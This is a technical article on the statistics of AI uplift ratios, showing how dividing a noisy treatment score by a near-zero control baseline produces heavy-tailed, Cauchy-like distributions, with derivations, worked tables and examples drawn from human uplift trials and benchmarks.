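# Heavy tails in AI uplift ratios: what happens when a noisy score is divided by a near-zero baseline

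## Uplift ratios and the noise in the two scores behind them

An uplift evaluation measures how much an AI system changes the performance of the people who use it. Researchers give the same kind of task to people with and without the system, score both groups by the same rules, and compare the scores. The control group normally has ordinary resources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard, adopts a definition that compares the AI model with "status quo tools" such as internet search. A capability evaluation is often simpler: it runs a model alone on a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and compares the result with another model's score, or with the same model's score before someone added a new method.

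*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes human uplift studies as an increasing influence on decisions about AI. Many of the results reach the public as a single figure, such as "4×" or "300% better", calculated by dividing one score by another. Both scores contain chance error, and when the denominator is close to zero, a small error in it can produce an enormous ratio.

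The term "uplift" is contested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that it presupposes an improvement, when AI access can also lower performance or leave it unchanged. In an earlier experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% (METR, 2026). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize". Here, "uplift" means only the comparison between the two scores, whether or not it shows an improvement.

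### One result, four numbers

Suppose people without the AI system answer 5% of the questions correctly and people with it answer 20%. The first score is the baseline, C, and the second is the treatment score, T. Four common measures combine these scores into a single number.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio (R) | T / C | 4× |
| Relative improvement | (T − C) / C | +300% |
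| Absolute uplift | T − C | +15 percentage points |
| Odds ratio | [T / (1 − T)] / [C / (1 − C)] | 4.75 |

Relative improvement is R − 1, so it has the same problems as R. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which gives 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19, for the control group and 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4, for the treatment group. The odds ratio is the treatment group's odds divided by the control group's, or 19/4 = 4.75. It equals R multiplied by (1 − C)/(1 − T), so the two ratios are close when both success rates are small and differ more as the treatment score rises. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% has an uplift ratio of 1.6 but an odds ratio of 4.

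When the scores are success rates, medical statisticians call the uplift ratio the risk ratio and the absolute uplift the risk difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, uses those names and reports both, with odds ratios in some further analyses.

Some publications mix the measures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate" but attaches an odds-ratio interval to the figure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines material uplift as a "relative increase" in capability, but its test requires a difference that is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range. A move from 5% to 20% would be large enough to pass, while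 a move from 1% to 4%, also a fourfold uplift, would not.

The ratio is attractive partly because it has no units, so readers can compare a result in exam marks with one in completed tasks. It also fits the way analysts often think about risk. Suppose someone calculates the expected yearly harm from an activity by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success does. If an AI system quadruples the chance of success, it quadruples the expected harm, whatever the other two factors are. Using a trial's ratio this way requires the large assumption that the people who matter for the risk would gain by the same factor as the people in the trial. A gain of 15 percentage points can't be used in the formula without the starting point. The ratio is also easier to report, since "four times as accurate" fits in a headline better than "an odds ratio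 of 4.75".

### How far a score can wander

The 5% and 20% scores are both estimates from one group of people on one set of questions, and another group or another set would have given somewhat different numbers. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of an estimated mean over imagined repeats of the study. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives it for benchmarks by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For n independent scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by √n. If each answer is either right or wrong and a share p is right, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 independent answers in each group, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points for the 5% baseline and 4 points for the 20% treatment score.

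The size of the baseline relative to its own error matters most for a ratio. This quantity, the baseline precision z, is the true control mean divided by its standard error. In the example, z is 5/2.2, or about 2.3. When answers are scored right or wrong, z equals √(nC/(1 − C)), which for a small baseline is roughly the square root of the number of correct answers expected from the whole control group.

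| Independent control answers | z if C = 1% | z if C = 5% | z if C = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 11.2 |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 22.4 |

Hard tasks therefore cost a study twice. They push the baseline down, and they leave few correct answers from which to estimate it.

An uplift ratio can be very noisy even when the difference between the two scores is statistically significant. Suppose the baseline is 5% and the treatment score is 40%, with 100 independent answers on each side. The difference of 35 points is about 6.5 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the AI system helped. The ratio is still noisy because it divides by the baseline, which is only 2.3 standard errors from zero.

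These figures assume independent answers, an assumption that human trials fit least well. Many trials are small. Zhang and colleagues had one cohort of 10 people and another of 47, and they mention earlier uplift studies with as few as 8 to 10 participants. If ten people answer twenty questions each, the study has 200 answers but far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence, because one able participant improves twenty of the answers. Miller shows the effect of this kind of grouping on DROP, a reading benchmark in which many questions share a passage. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and correcting for the shared passages raised it to 1.34, about three times as large. A correction of the same size in a control group would cut an apparent baseline precision of 6 to about 2.

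Benchmarks can also have few questions. HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, has 164. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) puts the standard error at about 4 percentage points for the score of a model that solves half of them. Some newer benchmarks for AI agents have fewer than 100 tasks.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the chance selection of questions for the test. Averaging several runs of the model reduces only the prediction noise. In an example that Miller works through, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two runs per question then cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. Error bars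 based only on the scatter between repeated runs are therefore too narrow, and they overstate the precision of the baseline. Repeated runs aren't an option for a human control group because people, as Wang remarks, "cannot completely forget their previous thoughts", so a trial that needs a steadier human baseline has to find more people or more tasks.

Graders add noise of their own when scoring an answer takes judgement. Gupta and colleagues had two technical and two operational experts score every submission without knowing which group had produced it. They brought in a further expert when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or at least 30 points on a 0–100% scale, and then averaged the four to six ratings. Averaging reduces the effect of disagreement between graders, but it can't remove a bias they all share. In their reporting checklist for benchmark tests,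 McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the number of items and runs, a measure of uncertainty, the human baseline, and the agreement between graders. That is much of what an outside reader would need to judge z.

### When the two scores move together

The errors in T and C are related when the two groups share questions or people. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Wang finds that language models of similar overall accuracy also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the errors are strongly related in comparisons between models. In the smaller cohort of Zhang and colleagues, each of the ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, so a talented participant raised both scores. In the larger cohort, each person worked in only one condition, typically on a single task.

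Gupta and colleagues combined the two arrangements. One group worked without the model on the first day and revised the same work with it on the second, a design called a crossover. The two scores in this group are bound to be related, since the second submission grew out of the first. Two other groups took part for one day only, one with the model and one without. To measure the model's effect on work that starts from scratch, the researchers compared the group that had only worked with the model (35 to 49 people, depending on the subject area) with everyone who had worked without it on the first day (85 to 92 people). Pooling the controls this way roughly doubles their number, which makes the baseline about 1.4 times as precise.

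A shared grader links the two scores in a different way. If a generous grader adds 2 points to every score in the 5% and 20% example, the absolute uplift stays at 15 points, but the ratio falls from 4 to 22/7, or about 3.1.

When people are randomly assigned to separate groups, with each person in only one group, the noise in one group's score is nearly independent of the noise in the other's. Some dependence usually remains because both groups tend to face the same questions. An analyst who cares only about those particular questions can ignore it, but one who wants to generalise to other questions of the same kind should not.

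Positive correlation between the errors in the two scores reduces the noise in their difference. With standard errors of 4 and 2.2 points, the standard error of T − C is about 4.6 points if the errors are independent and about 3.5 if their correlation is 0.5. Correlation can also make the ratio more stable, because when the baseline comes out low, the treatment score tends to as well. But it doesn't change the standard error of the baseline, so a baseline 2.3 standard errors above zero stays that close to zero however strong the correlation is.

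### Dividing by a small number

Hold the treatment score at 0.40 and let only the measured baseline change.

| Measured baseline | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4× | +30 points |
| 0.05 | 8× | +35 points |
| 0.01 | 40× | +39 points |
| 0.001 | 400× | +39.9 points |

The people with the AI system did equally well in every row. Between the first row and the last, the baseline fell by less than 10 points and the absolute uplift rose by the same amount, but the ratio grew a hundredfold. Most of that growth came at the end, where a fall of less than one point took the ratio from 40× to 400×. Overestimating the baseline changes the ratio far less. If the baseline had come out at 0.20 instead of 0.10, the ratio would have dropped from 4× to 2×. An overestimate can't push the ratio below the treatment score, but there is no limit to how far an underestimate can raise it.

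Ordinary bad luck is enough to move a study down this table. Suppose the true baseline is 5% and the control group gives 100 independent right-or-wrong answers. On average five are right, and the ratio is 8×. In about 3% of repeats exactly one is right, and the same AI system with the same treatment score earns a 40×. In a further 0.6% none is right and there is no ratio to report. (A measured baseline of 0.001 would take at least a thousand such answers, or a scale that allows partial credit.)

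Readers usually take "8×" as an estimate of a typical value that repeats of the study would scatter around and average out to. That reading requires the ratio to have a finite mean, which it has when the integral of |x| times its density converges. Very large values can occur as long as they are rare enough. If the measured baseline behaves like a normal variable, it has some probability of falling arbitrarily close to zero, and the density of the ratio falls off only as 1/x², which is too slow for the integral to converge. A reported "N×" may therefore come from a distribution with no mean, and this needs to be checked before asking how precise the number is.

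## The distribution of one noisy score divided by another

Whether an uplift ratio has a mean depends on its distribution, which depends on how the two scores vary. The standard model treats T and C as jointly normal. If the study were repeated many times, each score would follow a bell curve, with means μ_T and μ_C, standard deviations σ_T and σ_C, and correlation ρ between the two errors. The standard deviations are the standard errors of the two scores, so μ_C/σ_C is the baseline precision z. This is a reasonable first model because averages of many answers tend towards a normal distribution, although it gives some probability to negative scores, which no exam could produce.

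### From two scores to one ratio

Let f(t, c) be the joint density of the scores, which describes how thickly results cluster around T = t and C = c. The density of R at the value r is then

f_R(r) = ∫ |c| f(rc, c) dc, taken over all c from −∞ to ∞.

A ratio of 4 can come from 0.40 over 0.10, 0.20 over 0.05, or any other pair in which T is four times C. The factor f(rc, c) is the density at each of these pairs, and the integral sums over them. The factor |c| converts a width in ratios into a width in treatment scores. With a baseline of 0.10, ratios between 4 and 4.1 correspond to treatment scores between 0.40 and 0.41. With a baseline of 0.01, the same ratios correspond to scores between 0.040 and 0.041, an interval one tenth as wide.

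The integral is easiest when the scores are independent and both true means are zero, a case that MathWorld's *Normal Ratio Distribution* works through. The joint density along the line T = rC is then

f(rc, c) = e^(−kc²) / (2πσ_Tσ_C), with k = ½(r²/σ_T² + 1/σ_C²).

Positive and negative values of c contribute equally, and the integral of c·e^(−kc²) from 0 to ∞ is 1/(2k). Writing s for σ_T/σ_C, the result is

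f_R(r) = (1/π) · s / (s² + r²).

This is the Cauchy density. It has a single symmetrical hump that can look like a bell curve near the middle, but its tails are much heavier. If s = 1, half of all ratios lie between −1 and 1, and more than 6% lie beyond ±10. A normal distribution with the same quartiles would put less than one ratio in ten billion beyond ±10.

If the two scores are correlated, their ratio still follows a Cauchy distribution, but the curve is shifted and narrower. *The Distribution of the Ratio of Jointly Normal Variables* (Cedilnik, Košmelj and Blejec, 2004) gives its centre as ρs and its width as s√(1 − ρ²).

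### The general formula

Evaluations normally have true scores above zero. *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (Caginalp and Caginalp, 2018) derives the density of the ratio for any means and almost any correlation, to explain extreme price moves in financial markets. It models a relative price change as demand divided by supply, minus one, which has the same form as relative improvement.

Along the line T = rC, the exponent of the joint density is −½(Ac² + 2Bc + D), where

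A = 1/σ_C² + (r − ρs)² / (σ_T²(1 − ρ²))

B = −μ_C/σ_C² − (r − ρs)(μ_T − ρsμ_C) / (σ_T²(1 − ρ²))

D = μ_C²/σ_C² + (μ_T/σ_T − ρμ_C/σ_C)² / (1 − ρ²).

(D is their C, renamed to avoid a clash with the baseline.) A sets how quickly the density falls away along the line, and the density peaks at the baseline value −B/A. D, which does not depend on r, is the squared distance of the two true means from zero, measured in units of their noise.

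One more quantity, ω = B/√(2A), makes the integral compact. The positive baselines contribute

e^(−D/2) · [1 − √π ω e^(ω²) erfc(ω)] / (2πσ_Tσ_C√(1 − ρ²) A).

Here erf(x) is the error function, 2/√π times the integral of e^(−u²) from 0 to x, and erfc(x) is 1 − erf(x). For negative baselines, Caginalp and Caginalp show that the same integral applies with the signs of both means reversed, which turns ω into −ω and leaves A and D alone. Adding the two contributions gives the exact density:

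f_R(r) = e^(−D/2) / (πσ_Tσ_C√(1 − ρ²) A) · [1 + √π ω e^(ω²) erf(ω)].

If both means are zero, D and ω are also zero and the formula reduces to the Cauchy density. The formula also agrees with the version in *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (Nguyen, Masereel and colleagues, 2026), which takes it from a separate derivation and uses it for factory quality control.

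The formula is easier to understand as a product of two factors. The first, 1/(πσ_Tσ_C√(1 − ρ²) A), is the Cauchy density for scores with this correlation and these standard errors. Only the second depends on the true means. Cedilnik and colleagues show that this second factor is highest at the true ratio μ_T/μ_C and levels off at the same positive value in both directions. It concentrates probability around the true ratio, but far out it is nearly constant, so the density still falls as 1/r², as a Cauchy density does.

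Perfect correlation doesn't generally help. When ρ = 1, R = s + (μ_T − sμ_C)/C, so the noisy baseline C is still in the denominator unless μ_T = sμ_C.

### Ninety years of ratios

Statisticians have known most of this for a long time. R. C. Geary showed in 1930 that a transformed version of the ratio is close to normal if the denominator almost never turns negative. E. C. Fieller followed in 1932 with the exact density, for which Broda and Kan still give Fieller the credit. (Fieller's name is also attached to a confidence interval for ratios.)

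In *Ratios of Normal Variables and Ratios of Sums of Uniform Variables*, a 1964 report from Boeing's research laboratories, Marsaglia found little literature on the ratio of two normal variables beyond Geary, Fieller and a remark by J. H. Curtiss that a closed form was apparently impossible. The practical problem came from medicine, where doctors estimated how long red blood cells live by labelling some of a patient's cells, counting the survivors every five days or so, and fitting a straight line to the counts. The estimated lifespan was the point where the line reached zero, which is one noisy estimate divided by another. The report expressed the ratio's density as a Cauchy density multiplied by a factor built from the normal curve, and the result appeared in a journal in 1965.

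David Hinkley's 1969 paper became the most cited source. *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (Hanč, Hančová and Borovský, 2024) points out that Hinkley's paper compares the exact distribution with an approximation but doesn't derive it. Hinkley also disputed Marsaglia's claim that every ratio of correlated normals reduces to a ratio of independent ones, arguing that the original has five parameters and the reduced form has four. The objection fails because multiplying both scores by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, so one of the five parameters is redundant. Hinkley published a correction in 1970.

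### Why the middle can look normal

Hinkley's approximation needs only one step. As long as C is positive, T/C is at most r exactly when T − rC is at most zero. And T − rC is easy to handle, because a difference of jointly normal variables is itself normal. Therefore

P(R ≤ r) ≈ Φ( (rμ_C − μ_T) / √(σ_T² − 2rρσ_Tσ_C + r²σ_C²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The step fails only when C is negative, so the error can't exceed the probability of a negative baseline, Φ(−z). That is 2.3% when z = 2 and about one in 3.5 million when z = 5.

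*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (Tran, 2026) tested the formula against 150,000 simulated ratios in each of five settings, all with z of at least 5. The simulated and approximate distribution functions differed by less than 0.003, about what chance alone would produce in a simulation of that size. The errors in the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles were at most 0.0013. These results suggest that the formula is accurate for the bulk of the distribution, but percentiles between the 5th and the 95th provide little evidence about the far tail.

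R behaves differently in the middle and the tail because of the fraction inside Φ. For a normal variable, this fraction would be the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Close to the true ratio, the numerator changes steadily with r while the square root barely changes, so R behaves like a normal variable. Far from the true ratio, the square root also grows almost in proportion to r, so the fraction levels off at μ_C/σ_C, which is z. With z = 5, even a ratio of a million is only about five standard deviations out by this measure. If R were normal, that ratio would be vastly further out and far less likely.

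As r grows, the fraction in the approximation approaches z, so the approximate chance of exceeding r levels off at Φ(−z) when it should fall to zero. Φ(−z) is the probability of a negative baseline, which the formula in effect counts as an infinitely large ratio.

### When a normal approximation serves

A simpler approximation treats R itself as normal, with mean μ_T/μ_C and, for independent scores, a standard deviation of

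(μ_T/μ_C) · √(σ_T²/μ_T² + σ_C²/μ_C²).

Scientists routinely use this formula to propagate measurement errors. Díaz-Francés and Rubio proved in 2013 that it can be justified for independent scores with positive means, but only on an interval around the true ratio and only if the baseline is precise enough. *The distribution of the ratio of two independent normals*, a set of notes on their theorem, requires the baseline's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) to be below 0.1, which means z above 10. In the notes' plots for a true ratio of 2, the curve is nearly normal at z = 10, starts to depart from normal at z = 4 and is plainly different at z = 2.

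*A Note on the Ratio of Two Normally Distributed Variables* (Hayya, Armstrong and Gressis, 1975) sets a looser limit, accepting a coefficient of variation up to 0.39, or z above about 2.6, because it applies the limit to a transformed ratio and not to R itself. With a 5% baseline and answers marked right or wrong, reaching z = 2.6 takes about 130 independent control answers, while reaching z = 10 takes 1,900.

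Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, offers a third rule. Part of the treatment score's error moves with the baseline, and subtracting ρs times C from T removes it. What remains is independent of C, and after rescaling, the ratio takes the form

(a + x) / (b + y),

where x and y are independent standard normal variables, b is z, and a is the size of (μ_T/σ_T − ρz)/√(1 − ρ²). Marsaglia found this ratio to be close to normal if b is above 4 and a is below 2.256. In one example, with a = 0.5 and b = 8, the normal curve and the true density are hard to tell apart.

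Uplift studies rarely meet that rule. It applies to a weak numerator over a strong denominator, the reverse of what a successful AI system produces. If the two standard errors are equal and the true ratio is 2 or more, a is at least √3 times z whatever the correlation, so a is above 6.9 whenever the baseline's z is above 4. Marsaglia's plots for larger values of a, such as (7 + x)/(4 + y), show a single visible hump with a longer right side. Hinkley's approximation follows that hump very closely, while a normal curve does not capture its skew.

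The density can also have two peaks. It has one if a is at most 1 and two if a is above 2.256. In between, the number depends on b. The second peak comes from baselines that fall just below zero, which turn a positive treatment score into a large negative ratio. This peak is often far too small to matter. For (3 + x)/(15 + y), Marsaglia calculated a height of about 4 × 10⁻⁵³. It becomes visible when the denominator is close to zero. Hanč and colleagues plot a clear case with a = 2 and b = 0.25 for Hake's ratio, which physics teachers use to divide a class's gain by the largest gain it could have made. They report that actual classroom data usually give a single peak close to a normal curve.

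### The same treatment score over two baselines

Suppose the true treatment score is 0.40 and the true baseline is either 0.10 or 0.25, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.05 on each score. If answers are marked right or wrong, a standard error of 0.05 corresponds to 36 independent control answers at a baseline of 0.10 and 75 at 0.25. In Marsaglia's form, the ratios are (8 + x)/(2 + y) and (8 + x)/(5 + y).

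A treatment score eight standard errors above zero is practically never negative. Every negative ratio therefore comes from a negative baseline, and Hinkley's approximation needs only a small correction to become exact for all practical purposes. For positive r,

P(R > r) = Φ(z) − Φ( (rμ_C − μ_T) / (0.05√(1 + r²)) ).

| | Baseline 0.10 | Baseline 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline precision z | 2 | 5 |
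| True ratio | 4 | 1.6 |
| Highest point of the density | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Median | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Middle 90% of ratios | 1.9 to 14.8 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Middle 90%, normal approximation | 0.6 to 7.4 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Chance of exceeding 2.5 times the true ratio | 9.3% | 0.18% |
| Same chance, normal approximation | 0.18% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chance of a negative ratio | 2.3% | 1 in 3.5 million |

With the baseline at 0.10, the density climbs steeply to a peak at 2.9, well below the true ratio, and then declines slowly. A study has a 9.3% chance of reporting a ratio above 10, and the normal approximation understates that chance by a factor of about 50. The decline slows further out, with 3.2% of ratios above 20 and 1.3% above 40. There is also a second peak near −11, about 1/400 the height of the main one. Real test scores can't be negative, so they could not produce this second peak.

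Under the normal approximation, 94% of the ratio's variance comes from the baseline and 6% from the treatment score, even though the two scores have equal standard errors.

Raising the baseline to 0.25 makes the curve much closer to bell-shaped. The peak, the median and the true ratio nearly coincide, and the normal approximation is roughly right for the middle 90%. The curve is still somewhat skewed, with the 95th percentile 0.9 above the median and the 5th percentile only 0.5 below it. The second peak, near −21, remains but is about 300 million times lower than the main one.

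The tail is still heavy at the higher baseline, although an ordinary plot would not show it. The ratio exceeds 4 in about one in 550 studies, compared with one in 10 billion under the normal approximation. It exceeds 10 in about 14 studies per million.

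## The tail of the ratio and what sets its size

A more precise baseline makes extreme ratios rarer, but it does not change how fast the far tail decays. For any two jointly normal scores, apart from one degenerate case, the density of R approaches K/r² in the far tail, where K is the tail coefficient. K can range from several units to a number too small to matter.

### Deriving the tail

The density of the ratio is f_R(r) = ∫ |c| f(rc, c) dc, where f is the joint density of the two scores. For a large positive r, replace the baseline c with the treatment score u = rc as the variable of integration. Then c = u/r and dc = du/r, so |c| and dc each supply a factor of 1/r:

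f_R(r) = (1/r²) ∫ |u| f(u, u/r) du.

As r grows, u/r shrinks towards zero for every fixed u, and f(u, u/r) approaches f(u, 0). Very large values of u don't disturb the limit, because the joint density makes them so rare. What remains is

f_R(r) ≈ K/r², with K = ∫ |u| f(u, 0) du.

The joint density at C = 0 is the baseline's own density at zero, f_C(0), times the density of T among studies where C = 0. Therefore

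K = f_C(0) · E[|T| given C = 0].

In words, K is how often the baseline lands near zero, times how large the treatment score is when it does. The same steps work for a large negative r, with the same K, so the two tails are equally heavy. Integrating K/r² from x to infinity gives the probability of an extreme result:

P(R > x) ≈ K/x and P(R < −x) ≈ K/x.

If the treatment score is about 0.40, the ratio exceeds 100 only when the baseline falls between 0 and 0.004, and exceeds 200 only when the baseline falls between 0 and 0.002. The second interval is half as wide, and the baseline's density is nearly flat over such a short distance, so the ratio is about half as likely to exceed 200 as to exceed 100. The negative tail comes from the matching intervals just below zero.

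Extreme ratios therefore grow in proportion to their rarity. In the earlier example, with a true treatment score of 0.40, a true baseline of 0.10 and independent standard errors of 0.05, K is 0.43. One study in 1,000 has a ratio above about 440, and one in 10,000 has a ratio above about 4,300. A normal approximation to the ratio puts those two thresholds at 10.4 and 11.7.

When the scores are independent, the formula for K is a case of Breiman's lemma, a general result that Leo Breiman published in 1965. *On the Regular Variation of Ratios of Jointly Frechet Random Variables* (2011) makes the connection by treating a ratio as the numerator times one over the denominator. If C has a positive density at zero, 1/C exceeds a large x with probability of about f_C(0)/x. Under the lemma, multiplying by an independent factor whose own tail is light enough keeps the same power of x and only rescales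 the tail, here by the mean of |T|. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) extends the lemma to several dimensions. The numerator doesn't have to be normal, since any score on a bounded scale also works. The 1/r² tail therefore depends on the denominator having a positive density at zero, which real baselines may or may not have.

### The coefficient in full

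For a normal baseline, the density at zero is

f_C(0) = e^(−z²/2) / (σ_C√(2π)).

Among studies where C = 0, the treatment score is also normal. Call its mean m and its standard deviation v:

m = μ_T − ρσ_Tμ_C/σ_C and v = σ_T√(1 − ρ²).

m includes a subtraction because a baseline measured at zero is z standard errors too low, so a positively correlated treatment score will on average be ρz of its own standard errors too low.

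K needs the mean of |T|, which is the mean of a folded normal distribution (a normal curve with its negative half flipped over to the positive side). Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give the formula, and putting it in yields

K = [e^(−z²/2) / (σ_C√(2π))] · { v√(2/π) e^(−m²/(2v²)) + m[1 − 2Φ(−m/v)] }.

When m is at least twice v, the part in curly brackets is within 1% of m, so for most successful AI systems K is approximately m·f_C(0). K has no units, so rescoring both arms from fractions to marks out of 100 doesn't change it.

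The formula agrees with results that others derived by different methods. If both true means are zero and the scores are independent, K reduces to σ_T/(πσ_C), the tail coefficient of the Cauchy density. Gaunt and Sutcliffe (2026), in *The distribution of the ratio of products of independent zero mean normal random variables*, prove a general tail formula for a product of M independent zero-mean normal variables divided by a product of N others. With M = N = 1, their coefficient is also σ_T/(πσ_C). With M = 0 and N = 1, the numerator is the constant 1 and their coefficient is 1/(σ_C√(2π)), which is f_C(0) for a baseline centred on zero.

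Their theorem also applies to comparing two AI systems by dividing one uplift ratio by another. That calculation puts two noisy scores in the denominator, one system's baseline and the other's treatment score. For scores centred on zero, the tail then falls as ln(r)/r², slightly more slowly than for a single uplift ratio.

Marsaglia's density for (a + x)/(b + y) has the same limit. Marsaglia splits the density into a mixture of a pure Cauchy curve, with weight e^(−(a² + b²)/2), and a second curve that always has two peaks. Both curves fall as 1/r², and the second can supply nearly all of the heavy tail. In the example with a = 8 and b = 2, the Cauchy curve's weight is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, yet K is 0.43.

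### The theorem of Caginalp and Caginalp

The 2018 paper that supplied the exact density also contains a theorem about the tail. Caginalp and Caginalp state it for cases in which both scores are positive, their main interest, and cover the other combinations of signs in an appendix. In the notation used here, their density when both scores are positive approaches f₀/r², where

f₀ = [(σ_T/σ_C)√(1 − ρ²) / (2πP₊)] · e^(−z²/2) · [e^(−ω₀²) − √π ω₀ erfc(ω₀)]

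ω₀ = (ρz − μ_T/σ_T) / √(2(1 − ρ²)).

P₊ is the probability that both scores are positive. The expression looks unlike K, but ω₀ is just −m/(v√2), and erfc(ω₀) is 2Φ(m/v). Substituting both gives

P₊f₀ = f_C(0) · [vφ(m/v) + mΦ(m/v)],

where φ is the standard normal density. The bracket is the mean of T at C = 0 when every negative T counts as zero. Cases in which both scores are negative contribute f_C(0) · [vφ(m/v) − mΦ(−m/v)]. Adding the two brackets gives E[|T| given C = 0], and the total is K.

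In the running example, the treatment score is almost never negative, so the second contribution is negligible. The theorem's coefficient is 0.442, slightly larger than K, which is 0.432, because the theorem excludes the 2.3% of studies with a negative baseline and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

The definition of ω₀ above, which the paper gives first, is the correct one. A later passage repeats it with the bracket squared, which is a misprint. The square would make ω₀ positive and, in this example, reduce the coefficient to almost zero.

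### Baseline precision

K depends on the exponential of z squared, so z affects it more than anything else in the formula. In the table, the treatment score is fixed at 0.40, both standard errors are 0.05, the scores are independent, and only the true baseline varies. The last two columns give the chance that a study reports a ratio above 100, calculated first from K/x and then from the exact distribution.

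| z | True baseline | True ratio | K | Above 100, per million (K/x) | Above 100, per million (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 8 | 1.9 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.43 | 4,300 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.035 | 350 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.0011 | 11 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.000012 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Raising z from 1 to 2 divides K by about 4.5. The next three steps, to z = 3, 4 and 5, divide it by about 12, 33 and 90. A study with z = 1 has a serious chance of reporting an absurd ratio, but at z = 5 a ratio of 100 is too rare to expect in any realistic number of studies.

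K/x is slightly low because the baseline's density rises between zero and the edge of the interval that produces an extreme ratio. It is accurate within 10% only when x is at least roughly 5z² times the true ratio, which is 20 times at z = 2 and 125 times at z = 5. At smaller x, K/x can be badly wrong. At z = 5, it gives a 1.2 per million chance of a ratio above 10, but the actual chance is 14 per million. Hinkley's approximation works better for moderately large ratios.

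When the treatment score is well above zero and independent of the baseline, K simplifies to the true ratio multiplied by zφ(z). The chance that the measured ratio exceeds the true ratio by a large factor k is then about zφ(z)/k, which for a given k depends only on z. The value of zφ(z) is 0.24 at z = 1, 0.11 at z = 2, 0.013 at z = 3 and 0.000007 at z = 5.

This sensitivity makes K hard to estimate from a single study. Analysts don't know the true baseline, so they divide the observed baseline by its standard error and use the result in place of z. That estimate has a standard error of 1 by construction, so an observed value of 3 is compatible with a true z anywhere from about 1 to 5, the full range of the table. Even if the other inputs were known exactly, K could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 1.9.

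Errors in the standard error are worse. If an analyst overlooks grouping in the answers and gets a z of 6 when the true z is 2, the estimate of K will be too low by a factor of about three million. A low K is believable only if the standard error accounts for shared passages, repeated participants and other sources of grouping.

Other fields can often ignore the tail because they divide by quantities they measure well. *Effect of the measurement errors on one-sided Synthetic-RZ control charts* (2026), which is about monitoring a ratio of two quantities in factory production, uses an approximate distribution on the grounds that a stable process should vary by much less than its mean. That argument is sound at z = 10, where K is about 8 × 10⁻²² times the true ratio, but it doesn't apply to a trial in which the control group got five answers right.

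### The treatment score and the correlation

K grows in proportion to the treatment score, so a more effective AI system produces a heavier tail over the same baseline. Noise in the treatment score has little effect on K. In the running example, raising the score's standard error from 0.05 to 0.20 would increase K by less than 1%, even though the score would then be only two standard errors above zero.

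A trial that can afford more participants should therefore think about where to put them. Doubling the control group cuts the baseline's standard error by a factor of √2, which raises z from 2 to 2.8 and lowers K from 0.43 to 0.083. Doubling the treatment group leaves K at 0.43. (The extra participants would still make the treatment score more precise, which helps with the middle of the distribution.)

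Correlation affects the size of the tail only by changing the treatment scores that occur with a near-zero baseline. The next table gives K for three true treatment scores, with the baseline fixed at 0.10 and both standard errors at 0.05, so z is 2 throughout.

| Correlation ρ | T = 0.40 (true ratio 4) | T = 0.20 (true ratio 2) | T = 0.10 (true ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.486 | 0.270 | 0.162 |
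| 0 | 0.432 | 0.216 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.162 | 0.060 |
| 0.9 | 0.335 | 0.119 | 0.021 |
| 0.99 | 0.325 | 0.109 | 0.006 |

With a true ratio of 4, even a correlation of 0.9 removes less than a quarter of the tail. When the measured baseline is zero, two standard errors below its true value, the treatment score falls by 1.8 standard errors on average, from 0.40 to 0.31. Dividing 0.31 by a baseline near zero still gives a very large ratio. If the AI system has no effect, the same correlation lowers the expected treatment score from 0.10 to 0.01. The numerator and denominator then approach zero together, and K falls by about four fifths.

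Strong correlation is therefore most useful for comparing two similar models on one benchmark. Miller expects question scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models, and encourages publishing the correlation in technical reports alongside the paired differences and their standard errors. Readers could also use the correlation to calculate K. In a human trial with a large effect, the correlation would make little difference to K.

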